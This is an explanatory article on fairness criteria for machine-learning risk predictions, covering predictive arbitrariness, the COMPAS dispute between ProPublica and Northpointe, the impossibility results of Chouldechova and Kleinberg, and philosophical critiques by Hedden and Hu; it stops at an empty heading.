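# Fairness criteria in machine learning and whether arbitrary predictions are unfair

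## Two complaints about a prediction

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated predictions treat people fairly. Lenders, employers and courts use such predictions to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or release before trial. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers have argued for about a decade over how to test these predictions for fairness. Most tests compare groups, such as men with women or Black defendants with white ones. There is less work on how easily one person's prediction could have gone the other way.

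Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, illustrate the difference with 100 models that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend within two years. The models were trained with the same method and differed only in which records were randomly drawn from a single dataset to train them. Cooper and colleagues compared the models' predictions for two people whose records were not used in training. All 100 models predicted that the first person would reoffend, but they split evenly on the second. If a court picked one of these models at random, the first person's prediction would always be the same, but the second person's would be equally likely to go either way.

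Cooper and colleagues chose these two people as extremes, searching for one on whom all the models agreed and one on whom they split evenly. The pair is good evidence that a single method can produce both results, but it doesn't show how many defendants are like the second. The main text describes the run as 100 models, but the appendix describes it as ten.

The records behind the experiment describe defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom officials had scored with COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial risk tool that many US states and localities use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. The news organisation ProPublica collected the records for a 2016 investigation, which charged that the tool's mistakes fell harder on Black defendants, and COMPAS has been the field's standard example ever since. Singh and Castillo (2026),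 in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, liken the prediction of reoffending to a "model organism", the fruit fly of fairness research. (The 100 models are not COMPAS itself. Cooper and colleagues trained their own, on a version of ProPublica's data with 6,167 people in it.)

Two defendants could object to a system like this for different reasons. A Black defendant could object if, among people who never reoffend, the system flags Black defendants more often than white ones. That complaint is about differences between groups. The defendant on whom the models split evenly could object even if every group fared alike, because the result depended on which records were drawn at random, and nobody had a reason to prefer that draw to another.

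Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, describe a job applicant with the same complaint, that one model led to a rejection when another of similar accuracy might have approved the application. They do not blame the developer. Any model that makes mistakes could in principle have made them about other people, so a developer will usually face many models that are about equally good but fail different individuals. Researchers call the resulting conflict between models predictive multiplicity.

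The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* uses Joel Feinberg's distinction between cases where what a person is due depends on how others fare and cases where it does not. US constitutional law mostly handles comparative grievances under the equal protection clause and noncomparative ones under the due process clause. The complaint about arbitrariness seems closer to due process, since a person can make it without pointing to anyone else, by comparing their result with the one they would have had from another draw. Some scholars reserve the word "fairness" for comparisons between people and would call this a complaint about justice. The choice of label matters little, but it helps explain why a field that set out to measure fairness between groups took a while to notice the problem of arbitrariness.

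### How a classifier reaches a prediction

Both complaints concern a procedure that starts from a table of past cases, with one row per person. The columns that describe the person are the features. RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, has 43 of them. Twenty are fixed, such as the age at which someone's criminal activity began, and 23 can change, such as level of education. Another column holds the label, which records what the person later did, coded as one of two outcomes.

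Labels of reoffending are less reliable than they look. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a defendant as having reoffended after a new arrest within two years, a definition that follows the vendor's own guide. RisCanvi's label requires a new prison sentence that the person begins to serve within five years of release. Even this takes legal work to establish, because courts are slow and people sometimes go back to prison for a crime they committed before their first term. Singh and Castillo object to using arrest as a stand-in for crime because an arrest is not a conviction and arrest rates often differ between demographic groups. When a study counts a prediction as correct, it means that the prediction matched the label, which doesn't establish whether the person committed a crime.

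Training looks for a rule that predicts the labels from the features with as little error as possible. Logistic regression, the method used for the 100 models, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. This number, the score, estimates the probability that the person will have the outcome. Developers hold back some labelled rows so that they can check the rule on people who were not in the training data.

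A threshold turns a score into a yes or a no, and where to set it depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a person's probability of reoffending is *p*, a prediction of "will reoffend" is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and a prediction of "will not" is wrong with probability *p*. Let *A* be the harm of a false alarm and *M* the harm of a missed reoffender. Then "will reoffend" has the lower expected harm whenever (1 − *p*) × *A* is less than *p* × *M*, or equivalently, whenever *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *M*). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is one half, the value that Cooper and colleagues used. Someone who thinks a missed reoffender is three times as bad as a false alarm should set it at one quarter, and will flag many more people.

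The trained model and its threshold together form a classifier, which assigns each person to one of two classes. COMPAS instead gives scores from 1 to 10 and sorts them into low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) and high (8 to 10). To get two classes, ProPublica treated every score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, because the vendor's guide describes medium and high scores as the ones that interest supervision agencies. Cut-offs vary between the hundreds of US jurisdictions that use the tool, according to *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026), a draft study of a New Mexico jail.

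The complaint about groups involves two more terms, protected group and base rate. A protected group is one that the law singles out because of past mistreatment. In the United States the categories include race, sex, religion, disability and place of birth. COMPAS does not take race as an input, but *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that many features that each correlate only weakly with group membership can together reveal it. A base rate is the share of a group that actually has the outcome. Among the 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons that Singh and Castillo studied, the base rate of reoffending was 50% for people under 30 and 36% for everyone else.

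### Four ways a prediction can turn out

A yes-or-no prediction and a yes-or-no outcome can combine in four ways. "Positive" here means only that the classifier predicts the outcome, which is bad for a defendant. These are ProPublica's counts for 7,214 people in Broward County.

| | Predicted not to reoffend (score 1–4) | Predicted to reoffend (score 5–10) |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest within two years | 2,681 true negatives | 1,282 false positives |
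| New arrest within two years | 1,216 false negatives | 2,035 true positives |

The true positives and true negatives add up to 4,716 correct predictions, or 65% of the total. Accuracy can mislead, however. The textbook's example is a classifier that always predicts that a person will not have a fatal traffic accident in the coming year. It is almost always right but useless for telling who is at risk.

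Fairness researchers therefore work mostly with rates inside the table, which differ in their denominators. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives, here people with no new arrest, whom the classifier flagged. COMPAS scored 1,282 of these 3,963 people at 5 or above, a rate of 32%. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool scored as low risk, which was 1,216 of 3,251, or 37%. Both rates use a row total as the denominator. Using a column total instead, 2,035 of the 3,317 people whom COMPAS flagged had a new arrest, or 61%, so 39% of the flags were mistaken. The same 1,282 people are 39% of everyone flagged and 32% of everyone with no new arrest. People often confuse these two rates, and much of the dispute over COMPAS is about which of them should be equal across races.

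The base rate in the table, 45% (3,251 out of 7,214), is probably too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traces the problem to a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its two-year dataset. ProPublica applied a cut-off date to the people who had not reoffended but not to those who had, which left too many reoffenders in. The extra reoffenders are counted in the bottom row, so they also distort the 61%. They don't affect the false positive rate, which uses only the top row.

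### What makes a prediction arbitrary

None of these counts would reveal that the models disagree about the defendant, because they describe one classifier at a time. A trained classifier usually gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input, though a few designers deliberately add randomness. If a court adopted one of the 100 models, the defendant could submit the same details every day for a year and get the same prediction each time, so anyone who tested only that model would find it consistent.

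The chance comes earlier, in which model the training produced. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) attributes to Cooper, Frankle and De Sa the general point that running a machine-learning program once draws one result from a distribution of possible results. The learning process is therefore the thing to examine, meaning the whole procedure, including chance, that turns data into a model and could have produced other models.

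From here on, an arbitrary prediction is one that an equally defensible run of the same learning process could easily have reversed. If a prediction changes because the developer switched to a much less accurate method or trained on corrupted records, there is good reason to prefer the original, and nobody has a grievance. There is no such reason to prefer one random sample of the same records over another. Arbitrariness is a matter of degree, ranging from predictions that one run in a thousand would reverse, which are about as settled as statistical predictions get, to those that half of the runs would reverse, which are not settled at all. Researchers measure this with self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same learning process agree about a given person.

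Philosophers also call a rule arbitrary when it serves no purpose, even if people apply it consistently. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives the example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers.

A prediction can be arbitrary or wrong without being both, though the two are easy to confuse. Half of the models correctly predicted what the defendant in the even split went on to do, whatever it was, so an arbitrary prediction can be right. The unanimous prediction for the other defendant can still be wrong. Cooper and colleagues sorted people by how often the models misjudged them and found that a learning process can be highly consistent about someone and mistaken, at least by the label. Agreement among the models is evidence that the data and the method strongly favour one answer, but that answer may be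 wrong if the labels are poor.

A classifier that treats one group more harshly every time the developer retrains it is biased, but it may not be arbitrary, because the people it harms could get the same result from every run. Arbitrariness can be spread evenly across groups or concentrated in one, and a person in that group might complain of both bias and arbitrariness.

An arbitrary prediction is also different from an unexplained one. COMPAS is hard to explain from outside because, as Severson reports, its vendor has published which variables enter each scale but not their weights. That secrecy doesn't show that the predictions are arbitrary, since the weights might come out nearly the same on any reasonable sample of defendants. The models that Singh and Castillo trained for Catalonia are easy to explain. Each is a short list of whole-number weights, so an inmate who had the list could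 redo the sum and see exactly how it crossed the threshold. This would fully and correctly explain how the list produced the prediction, but not why the prison had adopted that list when another about as accurate might have put the same inmate below the threshold.

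## The group fairness criteria and why they conflict

Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, distinguish at least six kinds of fairness and find that some are incompatible with each other and with accuracy. Most are based on rates calculated separately for each group from its true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. These rates count different people, so the same classifier can look fair or unfair depending on which rate an auditor picks.

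In an invented example, a classifier predicts whether each of 100 people in group A and 100 people in group B will reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and reoffended (true positives) | 40 | 16 |
| Not flagged, but reoffended (false negatives) | 10 | 4 |
| Flagged, but did not reoffend (false positives) | 10 | 4 |
| Not flagged, and did not reoffend (true negatives) | 40 | 76 |

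The base rate of reoffending is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. In the formulas below, Y is 1 if the person goes on to reoffend and 0 if they don't, Ŷ is the prediction, S is the score the prediction is based on, and G is the person's group. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the classifier flags someone, given that they belong to group A.

### Selection rates and error rates

The simplest complaint open to someone in group A is that the classifier flags people like them too often. Demographic parity requires each group to receive positive predictions at the same rate:

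P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The classifier flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so it fails the criterion. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers the criterion well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may require similar proportions from each group, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats two objections to demographic parity from earlier work. A lender could satisfy the criterion by choosing carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among applicants from the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. This can happen without ill will, because a lender with little data about a group will choose badly within it. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect classifier whenever base rates differ. If two groups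 were the same size and a classifier flagged exactly the 50 people in group A and the 20 in group B who go on to reoffend, it would fail demographic parity despite making no mistakes.

Their alternative, equalized odds, compares only people who turn out to behave in the same way:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and for y = 1

With y = 0 the formula compares false positive rates, and with y = 1 it compares true positive rates (the shares of actual reoffenders who are flagged), or equivalently false negative rates. Someone who was never going to reoffend could use this criterion to object that people who would not reoffend are more likely to be flagged in their group than in the other. Someone in group A could reasonably object, because the false positive rate is 20% there (10 of 50) and 5% in group B (4 of 80). The false negative rates are equal, at 20% (10 of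 50 and 4 of 20), but equalized odds requires both rates to match, so this classifier fails, whereas a perfect classifier would always pass.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines the false positive rate with the wrong denominator. It divides false positives by everyone predicted to have the trait, instead of everyone who turns out not to have it, which gives the share of positive predictions that are wrong. In the example, that share is 20% in both groups, so a reader who used this definition would conclude that the false positive rates are equal, when one is four times the other.

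Hardt and colleagues also offer a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, for cases where one outcome makes a person deserving of some benefit. They write Y = 1 for that outcome, such as repaying a loan, and require only that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

People who would default get no such guarantee. Whether the example passes depends on what a positive prediction leads to. If the true positives were good borrowers who got loans, it would pass, because 80% of the good borrowers in each group would get one. In a court it would fail, because the people with a claim to better treatment are those who will not reoffend, and the classifier clears 80% of them in group A but 95% in group B.

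Someone might complain more broadly that a tool just works less well for people like them. Overall accuracy equality requires the same share of correct predictions in each group:

P(Ŷ = Y | G = A) = P(Ŷ = Y | G = B)

*Bias In, Bias Out*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, lists equal accuracy as a criterion, meaning an equal rate of correct classification across groups. In the example, accuracy is 80% for group A and 92% for group B. The criterion is flawed because it treats false alarms and misses as interchangeable. A tool could be equally accurate for both groups even if all its mistakes in one group were flagging harmless people and all its mistakes in the other were clearing people who reoffend.

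### What a flag or a score means

A judge cannot compare people by what they will do, because nobody knows that yet. The judge has a prediction and needs to know how far to trust it. Predictive parity requires a flag to be right equally often in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

The quantity in this formula is the classifier's precision, or positive predictive value (PPV). If precision were lower in group A, its members could complain that the court was detaining them on weaker evidence. In the example, precision is 80% in both groups (40 of 50 and 16 of 20), so the classifier meets this criterion.

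Calibration within groups applies the same idea to scores. In each group, the people given a score of *s* have the outcome at rate *s*:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s, for every score s

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain the appeal of calibration in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If a score of 0.7 corresponded to a 70% risk for men and a 50% risk for women, anyone using the scores would have a reason to treat a man and a woman with the same score differently. Chouldechova uses a weaker version, in which people with the same score must have the same risk in each group, but that risk need not equal the score. Only the weaker version can apply to the ten-point COMPAS scale, because a score of 7 is not a probability.

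The example fails both versions if the flag is the only score available. Flagged people have an 80% risk in each group, but unflagged people have a 20% risk in group A (10 of 50) and a 5% risk in group B (4 of 80). The developer could fix this by reporting three scores: 0.80 for all flagged people, 0.20 for unflagged people in group A, and 0.05 for unflagged people in group B. These scores are calibrated within groups.

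Chouldechova points out that calibrated scores can still violate predictive parity once someone applies a threshold. Suppose everyone above the threshold scores either 0.6 or 0.9, and 0.9 is common in one group and rare in the other. Each score corresponds to the same risk in both groups, but people above the threshold have a higher average risk in the group where 0.9 is common.

### Why equal precision leads to unequal error rates

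The classifier in the example has the same precision and false negative rate in both groups but very different false positive rates. This is unavoidable because the groups' base rates differ. Chouldechova shows why with an identity that links the base rate *p*, the precision and the two error rates within a group.

Take a group of *n* people, of whom *pn* reoffend. The classifier catches a share 1 − FNR of them, so there are *pn*(1 − FNR) true positives. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. (At a precision of 80% that is 0.2/0.8, or one false alarm for every four correct flags.) Multiplying these gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*n* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate, and *n* cancels:

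FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. The only factor that differs is *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds of reoffending.

A tool with equal precision across groups therefore cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates if the base rates differ. The exception is a precision of 100%, which makes the middle factor zero, and so the false positive rate is zero in every group. For example, a classifier that never raised a false alarm but missed a third of the reoffenders in each group would satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds. Tools for predicting reoffending are far less precise than this.

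The identity can also be used to calculate what the developer would sacrifice to equalize the false positive rates in the example. If the developer kept precision at 80% and lowered group A's false positive rate to 5%, the classifier could catch only 10 of group A's 50 reoffenders, down from 40. The developer could instead let group B's false positive rate rise to 20% and still catch 16 of its 20 reoffenders. The classifier would then also produce 16 false positives in group B, so only half of its flags there would be correct.

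Hardt and colleagues give a general method for equalizing error rates after training, which adjusts each prediction according to the person's group and, where necessary, at random. Here it could clear a random 4% of the people in group B whom the classifier had flagged, and flag a random 16% of those it had not. Both groups would then have error rates of 20%, on average, but nobody in group A would be better off. The argument for doing this is that it shifts the burden of poor prediction onto the decision-maker, who can regain the lost accuracy by collecting data that predict better for group A. Srebro told ProPublica that without equal error rates, one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty".

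Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ. A group's selection rate is *p* times its true positive rate plus (1 − *p*) times its false positive rate, where *p* is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same true and false positive rates but different base rates, their selection rates can match only when the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. The model then flags reoffenders and non-reoffenders at the same rate, so it predicts reoffending no better than a lottery, which would also satisfy both criteria.

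### The same conflict in scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the conflict remains even if judges are given the scores and no threshold is applied. Their criteria compare average scores instead of error rates. Balance for the positive class requires reoffenders to have the same average score in each group, and balance for the negative class requires the same for people who do not reoffend. Without balance for the negative class, non-reoffenders in one group receive higher scores on average than non-reoffenders in the other, though they have done nothing to warrant them.

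The proof is short. Within one group, let *x* be the average score of the people who do not reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do. Calibration determines the average for the whole group. If ten people each have a score of 0.3, their scores add up to 3, and calibration means that three of them reoffend. The same holds at every score, so the scores in a group add up to its number of reoffenders, and the group's average score is its base rate *p*. That average is also a weighted mix of *x* and *y*:

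(1 − p)x + py = p

Moving *py* to the right-hand side gives (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*). As long as *y* is less than 1, dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)(1 − *y*) gives

x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

If both balance conditions hold, *x* and *y* are the same in the two groups, and so is the left-hand side. The odds on the right, and therefore the base rates, must then be the same too. The only exception is when *y* equals 1, which forces *x* to be 0. Since scores run from 0 to 1, every reoffender then has a score of exactly 1 and everyone else exactly 0, which is perfect prediction. Calibration and the two balance conditions can therefore hold together only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. This closes Chouldechova's gap, because calibration also covers the people with low scores.

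The three calibrated scores from the example illustrate the conflict between calibration and balance. The average score for reoffenders is nearly the same in both groups, at 0.68 in group A and 0.65 in group B. For people who do not reoffend, the average is 0.32 in group A but about 0.09 in group B.

The proof doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to a parole board's estimates as much as to software. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can nearly hold only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all the conditions but don't guarantee it. One way to meet them is to give everyone the base rate as their score, but those scores wouldn't help a judge distinguish one person from another.

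### The dispute over COMPAS

These results grew out of an argument about the COMPAS risk score. In May 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* opened with two petty thefts in Florida. A Black 18-year-old who had grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter got a score of 8. A white 41-year-old shoplifter with convictions for armed robbery got a 3. Two years later, the 18-year-old had no new charges, and the 41-year-old was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse. Any tool that is wrong about a third of the time will produce some pairs like this, so the charge of bias rested on the error counts for each racial group, which ProPublica published in full using its cut-off of 5.

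| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% (1,901 of 3,696) | 39% (966 of 2,454) |
| Share with a score of 5 or more | 59% (2,174 of 3,696) | 35% (854 of 2,454) |
| False positive rate | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Precision | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |
| Accuracy | 64% (2,359 of 3,696) | 67% (1,644 of 2,454) |

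The article's central table showed that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk (44.9% against 23.5%). Among defendants who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have been labelled lower risk (47.7% against 28.0%).

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, answered with a 37-page critique. *Response to ProPublica*, published under the company's later name, Equivant, accuses the journalists of misspecifying regressions, defining terms wrongly and misusing the tool's errors. The company's main defence was predictive parity, meaning that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both races. ProPublica quotes it as calling the difference in errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently, and as saying that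 the error figures were of no practical use to people working in criminal justice. The company had a point, because a judge who sees a score of 8 doesn't know whether the defendant will reoffend, and so cannot apply an error rate calculated only for people who reoffend or only for people who don't.

Support also came from Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, who said they were not advocating for COMPAS or endorsing risk assessment at sentencing. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, their September 2016 rejoinder to ProPublica, they found similar rates of new arrests within each of the tool's risk categories. The rates for white and Black defendants respectively were 29% and 35% at low risk, 53% and 56% at medium risk, and 73% and 75% at high risk. They also objected that ProPublica had combined medium and high scores, but that choice doesn't explain the disparity in error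 rates. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as predictions of reoffending, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a larger relative gap than when it included medium scores. Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the whole range of cut-offs.

Both sides' figures were correct, but ProPublica calculated rates among people with the same outcome, while Northpointe calculated them among people with the same prediction. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) explained the connection in a *Washington Post* article, *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*. Among defendants with a score of 7, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended. If people in each risk category reoffend at the same rate whatever their race, and Black defendants reoffend more often overall, then a larger share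 of Black defendants must fall in the higher category. The same must be true among defendants who do not reoffend.

ProPublica's counts show roughly how strong this effect is. Among Black and white defendants combined, 62% of those with scores of 5 or more reoffended, as did 32% of those with lower scores. Suppose both figures had held exactly for each race. To fit the base rates, COMPAS would then have had to give scores of 5 or more to 65% of Black defendants and 25% of white defendants, and the false positive rates would have been 51% and 16%. The real gap was narrower because Black defendants reoffended somewhat more often than white defendants in the same score group. Meeting Northpointe's standard exactly would therefore have widened the gap in false positive rates, making COMPAS less fair by ProPublica's standard.

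ProPublica stood by its findings, but some of its arguments were flawed. It objected that COMPAS put 59% of Black defendants in the higher-risk group when only 51% reoffended, and 35% of white defendants when 39% did. But the share of people above a threshold depends on where the threshold is set and need not equal the base rate. In a technical response, ProPublica also cited likelihood ratios, which divide the true positive rate by the false positive rate and came to 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. It inferred that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. ProPublica's own table shows the opposite, since 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a higher score raises the odds of reoffending relative to the group's initial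 odds, which were higher for Black defendants.

The journalists also misstated the denominator. Their reply to the company said that 45% of "higher risk" Black defendants were misclassified, compared with 23% of white defendants with comparable scores. Those percentages are shares of the people who did not reoffend. Among defendants labeled higher risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants were misclassified, so the disparity is reversed.

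The stronger reply came from Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, who told ProPublica that the system might be unbiased from the point of view of the person passing sentence but biased from the defendant's. Chouldechova illustrates the possible effect with a hypothetical rule that gives a longer sentence to everyone above the threshold. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between Black and white defendants is then the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If scoring above the threshold added a year, Black defendants in Broward County who would not reoffend would get about 11 weeks more, on average, than their white counterparts. Some gap in false positive rates is mathematically hard to avoid, but a court doesn't have to add a year in prison for a high score. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest changing the consequence,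 for instance by replacing money bail with electronic monitoring.

The arithmetic doesn't show that COMPAS is unbiased either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods may lead to more arrests for the same conduct. If so, the difference in base rates that the whole argument depends on is partly a difference in policing. Northpointe also keeps its formula secret, which makes bias harder to check for. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* describes a surplus of reoffenders in the Broward County data, which affects Northpointe's best evidence, the precision figures, more than it affects ProPublica's evidence.

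Chouldechova later reinterpreted the scores in the same data so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. Precision stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants, close to the 70% that the identity gives for Black defendants if their two error rates match those of white defendants. ProPublica reported the change as a gain in predictive accuracy, which it was for the flags themselves. But achieving it with the same scores requires a higher threshold for flagging Black defendants, and COMPAS would then miss more of those who go on to reoffend. "You would have to treat people differently," Chouldechova told ProPublica. Officials in Broward County said that they had not changed how they used the scores.

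## Whether the group criteria state what fairness requires

ProPublica and Northpointe relied on different statistical criteria that they thought a fair tool should meet. Philosophers have since asked whether fairness requires either. A criterion could be a requirement, so that any tool that violates it is unfair. It could be evidence, so that a violation is a reason to look for unfairness but might have an innocent explanation. Or it could have no bearing on fairness. The answer determines how much the impossibility results matter. If predictive parity and equalized odds are both requirements, no realistic tool can be fair to two groups with different base rates, but a fair tool may still be possible if either is only evidence.

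### Coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that almost none of the criteria are requirements of fairness. A perfectly fair predictor would meet every requirement of fairness, so any criterion it violates is not a requirement. Hedden invents such a predictor because the fairness of real tools is too controversial.

Each person receives a coin at random and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The coins have different biases, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. To predict whose coin will land heads, the predictor reports the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No other method could be expected to do as well. The predictor ignores rooms, and a coin's bias has nothing to do with its owner's room, so nobody seems to have grounds to complain of worse treatment because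 of their room.

In Hedden's example, room A contains 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B contains 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, Hedden assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% (10 of 20) | 50% (10 of 20) |
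| Share predicted heads | 60% (12 of 20) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| False positive rate | 30% (3 of 10) | 40% (4 of 10) |
| False negative rate | 10% (1 of 10) | 40% (4 of 10) |
| Precision | 75% (9 of 12) | 60% (6 of 10) |
| Accuracy | 80% (16 of 20) | 60% (12 of 20) |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The predictor violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden lists, including demographic parity, equalized odds, predictive parity, overall accuracy equality and both balance conditions. It does so even though the two rooms have equal base rates, because room A has mostly clear cases and room B has only close ones. Predicting heads for a coin labelled 0.6 will be wrong 40% of the time, however fairly the predictor treats the coin's owner. Error rates therefore depend partly on how many close cases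 a group contains.

Calibration within groups is the only criterion that this predictor cannot violate, because its scores are the true probabilities. That alone doesn't show that fairness requires calibration. With these numbers, no score appears in both rooms, so we can't compare people from different rooms who have the same score. Hedden's reason for thinking that fairness might require calibration is close to the one Kleinberg and colleagues gave, that relying on miscalibrated scores would seem to treat people differently because of their group. Hedden concludes that no criterion "except perhaps calibration" is a requirement of fairness, though violations of the others may still be evidence of unfairness.

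*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden by Hertweck, Viganò, Heitz and Loi. They object that the coin predictor reads each person's chance from that person's own label, while a real tool infers it from other people's records. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, tries to repair the example by supposing that a factory makes coins in batches, that every coin in a batch has the same bias, and that someone labels new coins according to how earlier ones from the batch landed. The predictor now infers each coin's chance from other coins, and its error rates can still differ between rooms without apparent unfairness. But the repair only partly succeeds, because defendants with the same age and criminal record, unlike coins from the same batch, don't all pose the same risk. A court that relies on their average can therefore misjudge an individual in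 a way that someone relying on the batch label cannot.

The rooms also differ from racial groups in having no history of oppression, which affects both the features a tool uses and the outcomes it predicts. Hedden accepts this but replies that a single counterexample is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary for fairness. In a second version of the case, the tool predicts something like loan default, people may have acquired their features through an unjust process, and only the room assignments are random. The tool can still violate the same criteria without being unfair to anyone because of their room.

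This reply shows that fairness doesn't require equal error rates for every possible pair of groups. Fairness may still require them for groups whose mistreatment helped produce the data. The reply doesn't rule this out, because people were assigned to rooms at random, so being in a room had no effect on anyone's features.

Lazar and Stone (2023) defend a requirement of this narrower kind in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*. They argue that a model's worse performance for a systematically disadvantaged group can be grounds for moral criticism, whatever decisions people later make with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their account includes the condition that the developer could have improved the predictions for that group without unreasonably compromising those for advantaged groups. Room B gets less accurate predictions than room A, but its members are not disadvantaged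 and no better predictor exists, so the coin case gives no reason to reject this view. Deciding what counts as worse performance is difficult. For example, COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones, but also a lower false negative rate and slightly higher precision.

### What a score means for one person

The case for calibration rests on the idea that a calibrated score means the same thing whoever receives it. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that the score does not, because everyone belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, people who all received a score of 8 are divided into eight groups of equal size. These are the shares of each group with the predicted outcome.

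| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Among people with this score, 80% of each race and 80% of each age group have the outcome, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. It is not calibrated by sex, because 92.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women with this score have the outcome.

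Emily is a white woman of 20 with a score of 8. Her chance of having the outcome is 80% if a judge considers her as a white person or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if the judge considers her as a woman, and 70% if the judge uses all three facts. Knowing that the score is calibrated by race doesn't tell the judge which figure to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many classes, the outcome has different frequencies in them, and the person's probability depends on which class one chooses.

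Only a perfect predictor's scores could be calibrated within every group. If 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 reoffend, those who reoffend are themselves a group, and their rate is 100%. A defender of calibration could reasonably exclude that group because nobody could identify it in advance, but many identifiable groups would remain. Methods known as multicalibration calibrate scores across a large collection of overlapping groups. Hu accepts that these methods may improve accuracy, but argues that they would give scores the same meaning for everyone only if the collection included the right reference class for each person.

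The philosopher Benjamin Eva would instead decide in advance which groups are socially significant and examine only those. In Eva's example, an insurer scores drivers' risk by their credit rating alone. Old drivers are safer than young ones among those with good credit and riskier among those with bad credit, but old and young drivers with the same credit rating get the same score. Eva considers the scores fair to both age groups because the two mistakes offset each other. Hu replies that this is little consolation to an old driver with good credit, whose score is too high compared with a young driver's.

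Calibration by race means that a judge has no statistical reason to adjust a score by race alone, but it doesn't show that two people with the same score pose the same risk. Jamal, a 35-year-old Black man in Hu's example, also has a score of 8, but his group's rate is 80%, while Emily's is 70%.

Hu extends the objection to every group criterion used to draw conclusions about individuals. COMPAS wrongly flagged 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, but that figure isn't any particular defendant's chance of being wrongly flagged. A young man with several prior arrests might have faced a much higher chance, and an older woman with none a much lower one.

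### Violations as evidence

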